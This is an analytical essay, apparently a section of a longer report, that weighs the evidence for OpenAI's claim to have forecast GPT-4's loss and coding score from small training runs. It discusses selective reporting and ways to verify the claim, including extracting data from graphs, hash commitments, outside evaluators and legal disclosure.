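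This is not a success rate for forecasts like OpenAI's. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks required a model to write an answer, so they don't include coding. A task can also look irregular because the models are too small or too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one group of models whose losses covered a narrow range. They found a clearer trend in another group with a wider range. They also accept that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

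The same comparison showed that a good result in one experiment may not carry over to another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in the other. The two sets differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code.

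In their 2026 paper with two co-authors, Lourie and Cho write that a careful choice of measure can reduce the irregularity of task scores but not remove it. They make a more modest use of loss, relying on evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if nobody could have predicted those capabilities. If that holds, a developer can use a loss forecast to decide which of two designs will be more capable, without knowing what either will be able to do.

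## How the GPT-4 claim was received and how much weight it deserves

People began citing OpenAI's forecasts within weeks of the GPT-4 report, although nobody outside the company can recompute them. Some writers treated the forecasts as established fact, some researchers tried to build similar methods, and critics objected to how much OpenAI had withheld.

### Citing the forecasts as fact

Bowman's (2023) survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, written partly for lawmakers and scholars outside the field, reprinted OpenAI's graph of GPT-4's loss. Bowman wrote that scaling laws had allowed OpenAI to "cheaply and accurately predict a key overall measure" of GPT-4's performance, and used this to support the survey's first point, that language models predictably become more capable as developers spend more on them.

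Bowman cautioned that scaling laws generally predict only loss, so a company that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can't say much about which ones. Bowman doesn't mention the HumanEval forecast in this passage, although it is OpenAI's evidence that at least one ability was predictable.

Bowman's survey goes beyond the GPT-4 report in saying that the small models "collectively" took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. OpenAI gives a limit for each small model but no total. If the largest run in the loss forecast used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the runs would total 0.1% only if their combined compute equaled ten runs of that size. That is possible, but Bowman may have misread the 1/1,000 figure in OpenAI's abstract as a total.

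The 0.1% figure spread anyway. Engineering notes on sizing supercomputers for AI repeat it and cite Bowman instead of OpenAI. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, recommended Bowman's survey to its readers. Galileo's *What GPT-4 Technical Report Teaches About Building Safe AI Systems*, an article on a software vendor's website, claims that "independent validation" confirmed that coding performance was predictable from models with 10,000 times less compute. That result came from OpenAI itself, which gave the ratio as 1,000.

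OpenAI's staff kept repeating the claim too. *Intuitions on Language Models*, a September 2024 slide deck by Wei, cites the GPT-4 report for the statement that "certain metrics can be very predictable" from models with up to 10,000 times less compute. The word "certain" is a fair qualification, but the slide contains no data beyond what OpenAI had published 18 months earlier.

All these citations lead back to the same two pages of the GPT-4 report, so they do not confirm the report's claim. Bowman's acceptance deserves a little more weight than the others. Bowman was affiliated with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and describes the survey's points as views that researchers at private labs share fairly widely. People who did similar work apparently found the claim believable. But Anthropic also had an interest in the idea that scaling is predictable.

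### Using the claim as a research goal

Hu et al. and Schaeffer et al. tested formulas close to OpenAI's. Jiang, Zhang et al. (2025), in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*, borrowed only the general aim and tried to predict which facts a model will remember. They quote OpenAI's statement about its registered HumanEval predictions and point out that OpenAI did not explain its method in detail.

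The group, from Fudan University and ByteDance, spent $560,000 on training models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and also tested a public model with 1.1 billion. Their test has 12,468 facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Apple, headquarters and Cupertino. For every fact, they searched the training data and calculated

I(s,o) = P(s,o) · log[P(s,o) / (P(s)P(o))]

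P(s) is the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the object, and P(s,o) the share that mention both. The value is high when the subject and object often appear together and rarely apart. The group expects NVIDIA's headquarters to be easier to remember than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts.

They take the logarithm of this value, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and raise it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters. The exponent is meant to reflect the better memory of larger models. A fact with a rescaled value of 0.5 scores 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.47 for the largest.

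The scores correlate well with the models' accuracy, with an R² of 0.84 to 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the mean squared errors correspond to a typical miss of 21 to 24 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues could calculate their scores before training, but they used results from models they had already trained to fit the line that converts a score into an accuracy. OpenAI, by contrast, says it predicted the results of a model that was still in training.

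### Objections to the secrecy

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys research on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Berti and colleagues object specifically to OpenAI's forecasts, writing that the methodology behind them "remains undisclosed". The objection is partly fair, because OpenAI published its formulas but not the details behind them.

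In their survey, Berti and colleagues report that a forecasting method by Snell and colleagues, which fine-tunes small models on a task, works only up to about four times the scale of those models. They can give this limit because Snell's group reported it, but they can't give a similar one for OpenAI's method. They also overstate OpenAI's claim when they say that less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute was enough to anticipate its "performance", because OpenAI claimed that ratio only for loss.

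In *The Sparks of AGI?*, a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus attacked the secrecy around GPT-4. The post mainly responds to a Microsoft paper that called GPT-4 an early form of artificial general intelligence, and it doesn't mention the scaling forecasts. Marcus argues that OpenAI, like Coca-Cola, may keep its formula secret but shouldn't expect scientific credit for it. That argument also applies to the forecasts, since OpenAI presented them with equations and graphs in a technical report but left readers to take the numbers on trust. Marcus also complains that test questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. This complaint applies less to the loss forecast, because OpenAI says the test code was not in that data.

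Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, in *OpenAI* (2024), also covers GPT-4 in general. It gave OpenAI zero for disclosing training data size, compute, training duration and hardware, even though a figure rounded to one digit would have earned the point for compute. But full marks would not have made the forecasts checkable, because those questions concern the finished model and not the small runs.

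### Forecasters who relied on it

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) uses OpenAI's claim to forecast the future of AI, in a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer cites the 10,000 figure and argues that a trend that has held over eight orders of magnitude of compute should hold over the next eight. The Skeptic replies that no one cares about loss itself.

Another problem with the Believer's argument is that OpenAI's forecast covered four orders of magnitude, not eight. Errors in estimating the curve's floor matter more as the distance grows, so a forecast can succeed over four orders of magnitude and fail badly over eight.

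Patel's own estimate was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040. OpenAI's claim is one of many considerations in his essay, and he doesn't say how much it contributed to that estimate. A more reserved reader commented that they would not change their mind much about how well language models generalise until companies revealed more about how they had built them.

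### An outside forecast of GPT-4

A month before GPT-4's release, *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to forecast the model from public information. The forecaster estimated how much compute OpenAI had used, derived the likely number of parameters and training tokens, and put these into published scaling laws to predict the loss. A straight line fitted to earlier models then converted that loss into a predicted MMLU score. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* lists the assumptions behind this method, including that loss and scores are linearly related and that OpenAI had made no major algorithmic advances.

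The forecast was 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecaster calculated the error as 8.1% of the actual score and called the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, while the forecast implied 20.6%, or about 50% more errors. The forecast looks weaker still when compared with the previous record of 75.2%, because it implied a gain of 4.2 points and the actual gain was 11.2.

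| Way of measuring the same miss | Forecast | Actual | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 79.4% | 86.4% | 8% too low |
| Share of questions answered wrongly | 20.6% | 13.6% | 51% too high |
| Gain over the previous record | 4.2 points | 11.2 points | 63% too low |

The commenter's measure is better for scores near the top of the scale, where a few percentage points can separate a fairly dependable system from a very dependable one. The disagreement also shows why readers learn little from OpenAI's description of its own forecasts as "very accurate" without a number and a stated measure, since OpenAI could be describing a miss that someone else would call large.

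Part of the forecaster's error came from underestimating GPT-4's training compute. The forecaster guessed 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated about four times as much. OpenAI knew its own compute, so it should have been able to make a more accurate forecast.

The forecaster also claimed to have predicted GPT-4's loss fairly well, but the evidence is poor. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's loss on ordinary text, so the retrospective estimates it from the model's MMLU score, using the same earlier models as the forecast. The result, 1.85 nats per word, is close to the forecast of 1.87 but is not an independent measurement. The retrospective also wrongly converts GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, about 1.2 bits per word, to 1.73 nats instead of 0.83. Loss on code also isn't comparable with loss on prose.

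This outside forecast makes OpenAI's claim somewhat easier to believe. The forecaster got within 7 points on MMLU using public data and a badly wrong compute figure, so it would not be surprising if OpenAI, with its own small runs, forecast its model's loss well. The forecaster wrote that OpenAI's predictions were probably more accurate because the company had all the information, which is a sensible guess but not evidence of how accurate they were.

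### What trusting OpenAI involves

An outsider who accepts the claim is relying on testimony. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s and 1990s that scientists constantly have to rely on testimony too. In a large experiment, no one has examined all the evidence, so even the participants rely on each other. Hardwig considered such trust reasonable if the person testifying is honest, competent, careful and realistic about the limits of their knowledge.

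OpenAI trained GPT-4, so there is little reason to doubt its competence. Its honesty is harder to judge because it had a commercial interest in the claim. A company that says it can forecast its largest model's performance gives investors a reason to fund the next one. Bowman calls scaling laws a powerful tool for driving investment, because they let a team propose a training run that costs many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be worth having.

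OpenAI could report only accurate numbers and still make its method look better than it is by choosing which forecasts to mention.

### How easily luck can produce a success

Suppose a developer makes ten independent forecasts with a worthless method, and each has a 20% chance of looking right by luck. The chance that all ten miss is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That leaves an 89% chance of at least one success to report, and a 62% chance of at least two.

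A 20% chance of a lucky hit is plausible. If the small runs implied only that GPT-4's loss would fall somewhere in a 0.5-bit range, with every value equally likely, a forecast well inside that range would have a 20% chance of landing within 0.05 bits of the result. GPT-4's dot on the graph is large enough to hide a miss that small.

How much a success shows therefore depends heavily on how many forecasts went unreported. Suppose a reader initially thinks a method is as likely to be sound as worthless, and that a sound method's forecasts succeed 90% of the time and a worthless one's 20%. If the developer made one forecast and would have published it regardless of the result, a success should raise the reader's confidence that the method is sound from 50% to 82%. If the developer made ten independent forecasts and would have published only a success, the reader's confidence should rise to just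 53%.

OpenAI hasn't said how many forecasts it made, so outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-4. The danger is probably smaller for loss than for coding. Training directly reduces loss, and any developer testing a scaling law would look at it first. OpenAI might have measured loss on several texts and picked the best result, but those forecasts would have tended to succeed or fail together because they involved the same small runs and the same large model.

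OpenAI could have reported forecasts for many abilities, but it did so only for HumanEval. It was more forthcoming within HumanEval, where it at least described the results for all six groups of problems.

Flexible curve fitting creates a similar risk even with a single forecast. But if OpenAI made its forecasts without results from the GPT-4 run, as it says, it could not have adjusted the curve to match GPT-4's actual performance.

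### Reasons to believe the claim

OpenAI's spending on GPT-4 suggests that it trusted its small runs to find settings that would work at scale. By its own account, it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure, and it relied on smaller models to find GPT-4's settings. But OpenAI made the loss forecast after the large run had started, so it did not decide to fund the run based on that forecast. The spending is therefore much weaker evidence that the company could predict the final loss to within 1%.

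OpenAI's admissions also make its claim more credible. It disclosed that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest HumanEval problems, which it could have left out without anyone noticing. It also admits in the report that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, got into the training data by accident, and says it dropped those results. A company willing to invent a success would be less likely to volunteer such things. Still, the HumanEval admission did OpenAI little harm, because a shortfall on easy problems would worry few customers.

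Many insiders could also have contradicted a false claim. The GPT-4 report ends with a list of who contributed to what, and if OpenAI had invented the result, everyone who had seen the small runs and the final loss would have had to stay silent. That makes invention unlikely. Insiders' silence is weaker evidence against selective reporting, because fewer people would know about every forecast, and they might not think it wrong to leave some out. Confidentiality also keeps people quiet. Patel writes that researchers at the large labs were eager to explain why they were so confident about future progress, then remembered that they couldn't.

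A group can also be sincere and mistaken. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes the case of N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. The rays do not exist, but more than 40 French scientists reported seeing the slight brightening of a spark that was supposed to reveal them. Training loss leaves less room for wishful thinking because a computer records it as a number, but there is more room when developers decide which small runs were faulty enough to discard.

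Later open results support the claim better than any of this, because they don't require trusting OpenAI. Marin's success with Delphi shows that loss forecasts of this kind can work, at least over a shorter extrapolation. There is much less open evidence for the coding forecast, so readers have to rely more on OpenAI's word.

### Why it matters that the forecast came first

OpenAI's graph would look the same if the company had drawn the curve after seeing GPT-4's final loss. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether designing a theory to fit a known result should affect how strongly that result supports it. In Dellsén's terms, a hypothesis *accommodates* data it was designed to fit and *predicts* data it fits without having been designed to.

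On this definition, a forecast can be a prediction even if the result already existed, as long as the forecaster didn't use it. General relativity correctly accounted for a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and many philosophers call that a prediction because Einstein apparently didn't use the peculiarity to build the theory. The LessWrong forecast was likewise a prediction of GPT-4's score, although GPT-4 had finished training about six months earlier. OpenAI's statements that neither used results from the GPT-4 run therefore bear directly on whether the forecasts were predictions. A verifiable date showing that a forecast came before the result would support those statements, because nobody can use a result that doesn't exist yet.

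Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. An overfitted curve follows accidental irregularities in the data, so it tends to fail on new data. If OpenAI had published its small runs, outsiders could test for overfitting by holding out the largest ones. The timing of OpenAI's forecast would then matter much less.

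Because OpenAI withheld the runs, readers have to rely on the timing of the forecast instead of that test, and only OpenAI can vouch for the timing. A false statement about it would be serious. *State of the field*, an article on why novel predictions matter, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered, and quotes the philosopher Gardner's 1982 judgment that such a lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results".

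Dellsén also makes a counterargument that, other things being equal, readers should trust reported data a little less when they confirm a prediction. Someone who has announced a prediction has a motive to invent results or drop awkward ones, whereas someone fitting a hypothesis to existing data can simply change the hypothesis. One of Dellsén's examples is the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who made up a series of semiconductor experiments and was found out because different sets of published data contained identical random noise. Nothing suggests that OpenAI invented anything, but that kind of duplication would be much harder to detect in a graph published without a table of its values.

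Dellsén expresses the argument with a rule from probability theory, Jeffrey conditionalization, for learning from data that may be wrong:

P_new(H) = P(H|D) · P_new(D) + P(H|¬D) · P_new(¬D)

OpenAI claims that it made a blind forecast of GPT-4's performance and that the result was close. Suppose a reader would be 80% confident that OpenAI's method is sound if they knew this claim was true, and 40% confident if they knew it was false. A reader who is 95% sure of the claim should then be 78% confident in the method, and one who is 60% sure should be 64% confident. Publishing the data could move the second reader towards the first. But even complete trust in OpenAI would raise either reader's confidence only to 80%, because a genuine success still leaves some doubt about the method.

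### One success and a reliable method

OpenAI's own wording conflates these two beliefs. In its report, OpenAI says that its improvements let it "reliably predict" some aspects of GPT-4's performance, and in its launch post it begins a sentence with "Now that we can accurately predict the metric we optimize during training". Both phrases describe a lasting ability, but the evidence comes from one large model.

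It is reasonable to believe that the loss forecast succeeded, at least to within the roughly 0.05 bits that can be read from the graph. The claim is modest compared with later open work, and many people would have known if it were false. But a method that works only a third of the time could easily succeed once, whereas it would succeed ten times in a row less than once in 50,000 tries. A full record of forecasts would therefore be far more informative than one success.

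The loss graph is a little stronger evidence than a single successful prediction. If the small runs lie close to one smooth curve across a millionfold range of compute, the middle-sized ones were probably predictable from the smallest. That is some evidence that the method is dependable, although OpenAI chose which runs to plot.

Training twice with the same recipe may not produce the same abilities. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on artificial tasks, such as counting, with different random starting points. Around the size at which a skill first appeared, the models split into those that had learned it and those that had not. A forecast that such a skill will appear could therefore be right for one training run and wrong for the next. OpenAI says it chose to look at loss partly because loss is less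 noisy than other measures. That is a good reason to trust its loss forecast more than its coding forecast, and not to treat success on one as evidence that the company could predict the other.

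## Ways to check a claim whose data are withheld

A claim like OpenAI's, that it forecast GPT-4's performance from small runs, could be wrong or misleading in five separate ways. The small runs may not have had the results OpenAI reports, or the fit may be faulty. OpenAI may have made the forecast later than it says, or misreported GPT-4's final result. It may also have made other forecasts that failed. Checking one of these possibilities may not settle the others. For example, confirming GPT-4's final score would not show whether OpenAI wrote down its forecast before seeing that score.

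### Reading numbers off a graph

Researchers found a mistake in the Chinchilla scaling law by recovering data from a graph. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for the 2022 paper that introduced the law, but they published the individual results only as dots on graphs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of those results from a single graph.

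Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF into a format that lists every dot's coordinates and colour as text. They used the axis labels to turn coordinates into sizes and compute, then matched the colours to the graph's colour scale. The scale has 256 colours, so they could recover loss only to within about 0.01. One axis had no tick marks, so they had to assume each label was centred on its value.

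Besiroglu and colleagues then dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 points. The published coefficients implied that the best model of Chinchilla's size would train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's group had used 20, which agreed with both their other two methods and the new fit. Hoffmann's group also gave too narrow a range, only 0.001 wide, for the exponent that sets how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get a range that narrow.

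One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The group had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The paper had also rounded another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised one term of the formula by 13% for a typical dataset. The more precise value was still in comments in the paper's source files.

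Others have repeated the extraction. Shape of Code's *chinchilla scaling a replication using the pdf* (2024) describes recovering model and training sizes directly from the PDF. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recovered 115 runs from a plot that shows loss on an axis instead of by colour. Their range for the same exponent was about 0.045 wide, close to the width of the corrected range.

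### What GPT-4's graph could still reveal

An outsider can recover more precise values from OpenAI's loss graph if the PDF stores it as a vector graphic rather than an image. A vector graphic contains coordinates for every dot, while an image contains only pixels. Sun and Xiao estimate that tracing an image by hand gives two or three significant figures. From a vector graphic, they can typically recover values to within a thousandth of the axis range or better.

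A thousandth of the vertical axis on GPT-4's loss graph is 0.005 bits. In an image of the graph, GPT-4's dot could hide a prediction error ten times that size, 0.05 bits, from the eye. A vector file would give the position of the dot's centre, so an outsider could measure its distance from the fitted line.

The horizontal axis gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Write C₄ for GPT-4's compute and x for the fraction C/C₄. OpenAI's formula then becomes

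L = (a · C₄^b) · x^b + c

An outsider can recover the exponent b, the floor c and the product in brackets, which together give the forecast at x = 1, but can't recover a without knowing C₄. In the invented example from the opening section, the product is 0.2 and the exponent is −0.1, so a is about 63 if the large run used 10²⁵ FLOP and about 73 if it used four times as much. The forecast is 1.20 in both cases.

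Even with the rescaled axis, an outsider could check the forecast by refitting the curve without GPT-4, leaving out the largest of the small runs to see whether the others predict them, and calculating a margin of error. But the rescaling prevents a comparison with other developers' efficiency. The graph also omits each run's parameter and token counts, so nobody can tell from it whether OpenAI tuned the small models well.

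*Logarithmic-time Schedules* has already extracted the plotted points. An outsider could also test OpenAI's statement that the fitted line excludes GPT-4 by fitting one curve with GPT-4's point and one without it, then checking which matches the printed line. But if GPT-4's result was very close to the forecast, the two curves would be almost identical and the test would be inconclusive.

A different curve wouldn't prove that OpenAI made a mistake, because fitting involves many choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, varied the formula, the optimizer and other parts of the procedure, and found that every choice it examined affected the result. OpenAI describes only its formula, so an outsider would have to try several reasonable procedures and check whether GPT-4 falls near the curve each one produces.

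Reading values off a graph can recover the small runs, the fit and the final result plotted on it. It can't show when OpenAI made the forecast, which runs and forecasts the company left out, or whether the plotted numbers are true. Sun and Xiao can prove that they recovered the plotted values by redrawing the graph and comparing it with the original, but an invented dataset would pass that test too.

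### Testing the released model

Anyone with access to GPT-4 can run HumanEval on it. One attempt at each of the 164 problems gives a rough score, since luck can move a score near 67% by up to about 4 points. With 100 attempts at each problem, luck moves the score by less than half a point. That requires generating 16,400 short programs, which most research groups can afford.

An outsider's result still wouldn't directly test OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI measured its 67% on the base model, before the fine-tuning that taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, and the public has mostly used fine-tuned versions. OpenAI reports that the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, but writing code is a different kind of task. If an outsider got 62% or 72%, fine-tuning could explain the difference.

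The forecast itself is even harder to test, because it covered problems that OpenAI had grouped by how well its private small models did on them. Without those results or a list of the groups, an outsider doesn't know which 23 problems the published graph covers.

Outsiders cannot measure GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's codebase, because they have neither the text nor the base model. They also depend on OpenAI to keep the original version of GPT-4 available, because the weights are secret.

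A future developer could avoid most of these difficulties by forecasting a score on a named public test for the version it plans to release. It would only have to list the test problems and keep that version available for a while. Outsiders could then confirm the final result, but still not that the forecast came first.

### Publishing a hash of the forecast

A developer may want to prove that it made a forecast before training without revealing the forecast to competitors. A cryptographic hash makes this possible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and no known method can find two files with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

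1. The developer writes a file containing the predicted value, its margin of error, the test, the formula and the scoring rule.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Otherwise someone who guessed the wording could try every plausible forecast. There are only 101 two-decimal values from 1.00 to 2.00, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second.
3. It posts the hash somewhere that gives a reliable date and doesn't allow later changes, such as a public registry or a printed newspaper.
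4. After the large run, it publishes the file. Anyone can hash it again and check that the two strings match.

If a file's hash matches the one the developer posted earlier, the file existed when the hash was posted and nobody has altered it since. Marin got the same protection by registering its Delphi forecast in public, which is simpler for a developer that doesn't need to keep its forecast secret.

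The hash doesn't show how the developer arrived at the forecast. The developer could have invented the small runs in the file, or used early results from the large run. Outsiders usually don't know when a run began, so they can't tell whether a hash dated 1 March was made the day before training started or several weeks into it. Early results can make a forecast much more accurate, as Li and Liu found with Marin's largest model. OpenAI made its loss forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run started, so a hash would not have shown whether the forecast used early results from that run.

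A developer can also cheat by posting several hashes. Suppose it expects a loss between 1 and 2 bits and posts a separate hash for each of ten forecasts (1.05, 1.15 and so on up to 1.95). If the loss falls in that range, one forecast will be within 0.05 bits of it. The developer can then publish that forecast, which the hash correctly dates to before the result, and never mention the other nine.

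A developer that publishes hashes of its forecasts could later reveal only the successful ones. To prevent this, it can name one public list in advance and promise to reveal the forecast behind every hash on the list by a fixed date. Readers should ignore forecasts that weren't on the list and count any listed forecast that isn't revealed by then as a failure. It would be simpler still to put all the forecasts for a model in one file and publish a single hash of it, because the developer couldn't then reveal a success without revealing the misses.

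Hashing a file of forecasts takes a few minutes and reveals nothing about them until the developer releases the file. The developer then has to publish any forecasts that turned out wrong, which is harder. It is too late to use this check for GPT-4, because OpenAI's report doesn't mention a hash, and a hash posted today could prove only that the file exists today.

### Giving an evaluator access to the records

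An outside evaluator could examine all five parts of a claim without making the data public. The evaluator would read the logs of the small runs, repeat the fit, look for dated copies of the forecast, measure the final loss and ask staff about forecasts that failed. Checking for failed forecasts would be hardest, since neither a search nor an interview can prove that no other forecast existed.

The closest precedent is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, not a forecast from small runs, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR needed much of the same confidential material that checking such a forecast would require. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,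 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists pretraining metrics, training compute, internal benchmark scores and "forecasts of a future model's metrics" among the things Anthropic shared.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the project. Checking one forecast this way should take much less time, since the main records would be a few dozen training logs, a fitting script and a dated file.

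Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't recalculate the result. If a forecast were checked on these terms, a second party would have seen the evidence, but readers still couldn't audit it.

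Redaction might weaken a check of a loss forecast less than a check of Anthropic's pace. The evidence about pace was sensitive because it could help competitors speed up. An evaluator checking a loss forecast could publish the predicted value, the observed value, the date of the record and a statement that it had repeated the fit. Competitors would not learn how to train a better model from any of this.

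Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the general case for letting independent evaluators examine unpublished information. The company considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

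A second METR project shows the kind of discrepancy an evaluator can find. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

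Anthropic's public wording was less informative than the private figures, though not false. OpenAI's "high accuracy" could have the same problem, and someone who saw both the forecast and the result could find out in minutes.

Forecasts from small runs are also easier to check than most of what evaluators now examine, because a loss predicted beforehand can be compared with the loss measured afterwards. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans to audit AI companies are advancing faster than the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

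### Whether OpenAI has shown its scaling data to anyone

OpenAI promised in 2023 to share further technical details with third parties, but no available record shows that it gave any of them the data behind the GPT-4 forecasts. METR lists several projects involving OpenAI. They include a 2025 review of methods for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a 2026 pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. No title on the list mentions small training runs or forecasts based on them. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, also tested GPT-4 before release, but for its ability to act autonomously.

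OpenAI may have shown the data privately to investors or to Microsoft, but this helps the public only if someone who saw the data reports what they found.

### What the law could reach

US securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of securities, including sales by private companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An invented forecast could be material, because an investor deciding whether to fund a larger model would want to know whether the company can predict the model's performance.

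A lawsuit over GPT-4 would still face serious obstacles. "High accuracy" is vague, and courts often assume that investors don't rely on vague praise. An investor would also have to set out specific evidence of deliberate or reckless deception before the court would normally order OpenAI to hand over documents. Because that evidence is in the documents, the investor would probably need a whistleblower. The deadline to sue is at most five years after the statement, which is March 2028 for the GPT-4 report.

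The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive. If a developer repeated a forecasting claim in one, its lawyers would want to see the evidence first. That internal check could be more useful than the threat of a suit, although outsiders still wouldn't see the data.

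Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information directly from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers for supplying misleading information, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the main design choices.

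But the Act doesn't require anyone to forecast loss, and the Commission can ask for additional information only to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. A claim about prediction in a technical report would rarely give it a reason to ask, though a forecast used in a risk assessment might. If a developer argued that its next model would be safe because it had predicted modest abilities from small runs, the Commission could reasonably ask for the data from those runs. It would have to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn only its conclusion.

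The Commission's powers are probably of little use for GPT-4. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. If OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4 in Europe by then, the Commission will have little reason to investigate it.

The US Congress could also demand the records. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. A congressional committee could also subpoena OpenAI for the GPT-4 forecasts, without first showing that anything was false. It would need a legislative purpose and enough interest in a model from 2023.

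### Releasing the 2022 records

OpenAI could still publish its records. The most useful would be the registered HumanEval predictions, the loss forecast, a table of the small runs, and the script that fitted the curves. With these, readers could see the size of every error, including the miss on the easiest problems. They might also be able to tell whether OpenAI chose the group of problems in its graph before it knew the results.

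The competitive reasons for secrecy have weakened. The best models now do far better than GPT-4 on HumanEval, and OpenAI has released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which are more capable than GPT-4. Data from the small runs might still reveal something about the methods OpenAI uses today. To limit this, OpenAI could leave out model sizes and training settings and publish only relative compute and loss, which are enough to repeat the fit.

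Outsiders could check a new table against the graph published in March 2023. If the PDF stores the graph in vector form, a false table would be very unlikely to match. Sun and Xiao put the probability that 20 unrelated points would match by chance at no more than about 1 in 10¹²⁰. A match would show that OpenAI hadn't changed the plotted values since 2023, but not that the values were originally correct or that OpenAI hadn't discarded other runs.

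The date would be harder to establish, because OpenAI could easily alter the dates on its own files. The best evidence would be copies outside its control, such as old emails on another company's servers or a cloud provider's backups. Only a copy from before August 2022 would show that the HumanEval forecast was made before training ended.

Outsiders could not be sure that a developer's public list of forecasts was complete, but former employees could compare it with what they remember and would have something specific to dispute.

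### What each check would cost the developer

| Check | What it reaches | Possible for GPT-4? | Possible for future runs? | Cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the graphs | Plotted small runs, fit and plotted result | Yes | Yes, if the developer publishes graphs | None beyond publishing the graph |
| Testing the released model | Final score on public tests | Roughly, while the model is available | Yes, if the forecast names the test and version | Keeping the model available |
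| Hash of the forecast | Date, plus failed forecasts if the developer opens every hash | No | Yes | A few minutes, then publishing any failures |
| Outside evaluator | All five parts, though never certainty about failed forecasts | Yes, if OpenAI kept the records | Yes | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Legal demand | The records an authority or court asks for | Unlikely | Yes, if the claim is in a share filing or risk assessment | Legal fees, and penalties for a false claim |
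| Late release | Small runs, fit and result, and the date if outside copies exist | Yes | Yes | Staff time and whatever secrets the records still hold |

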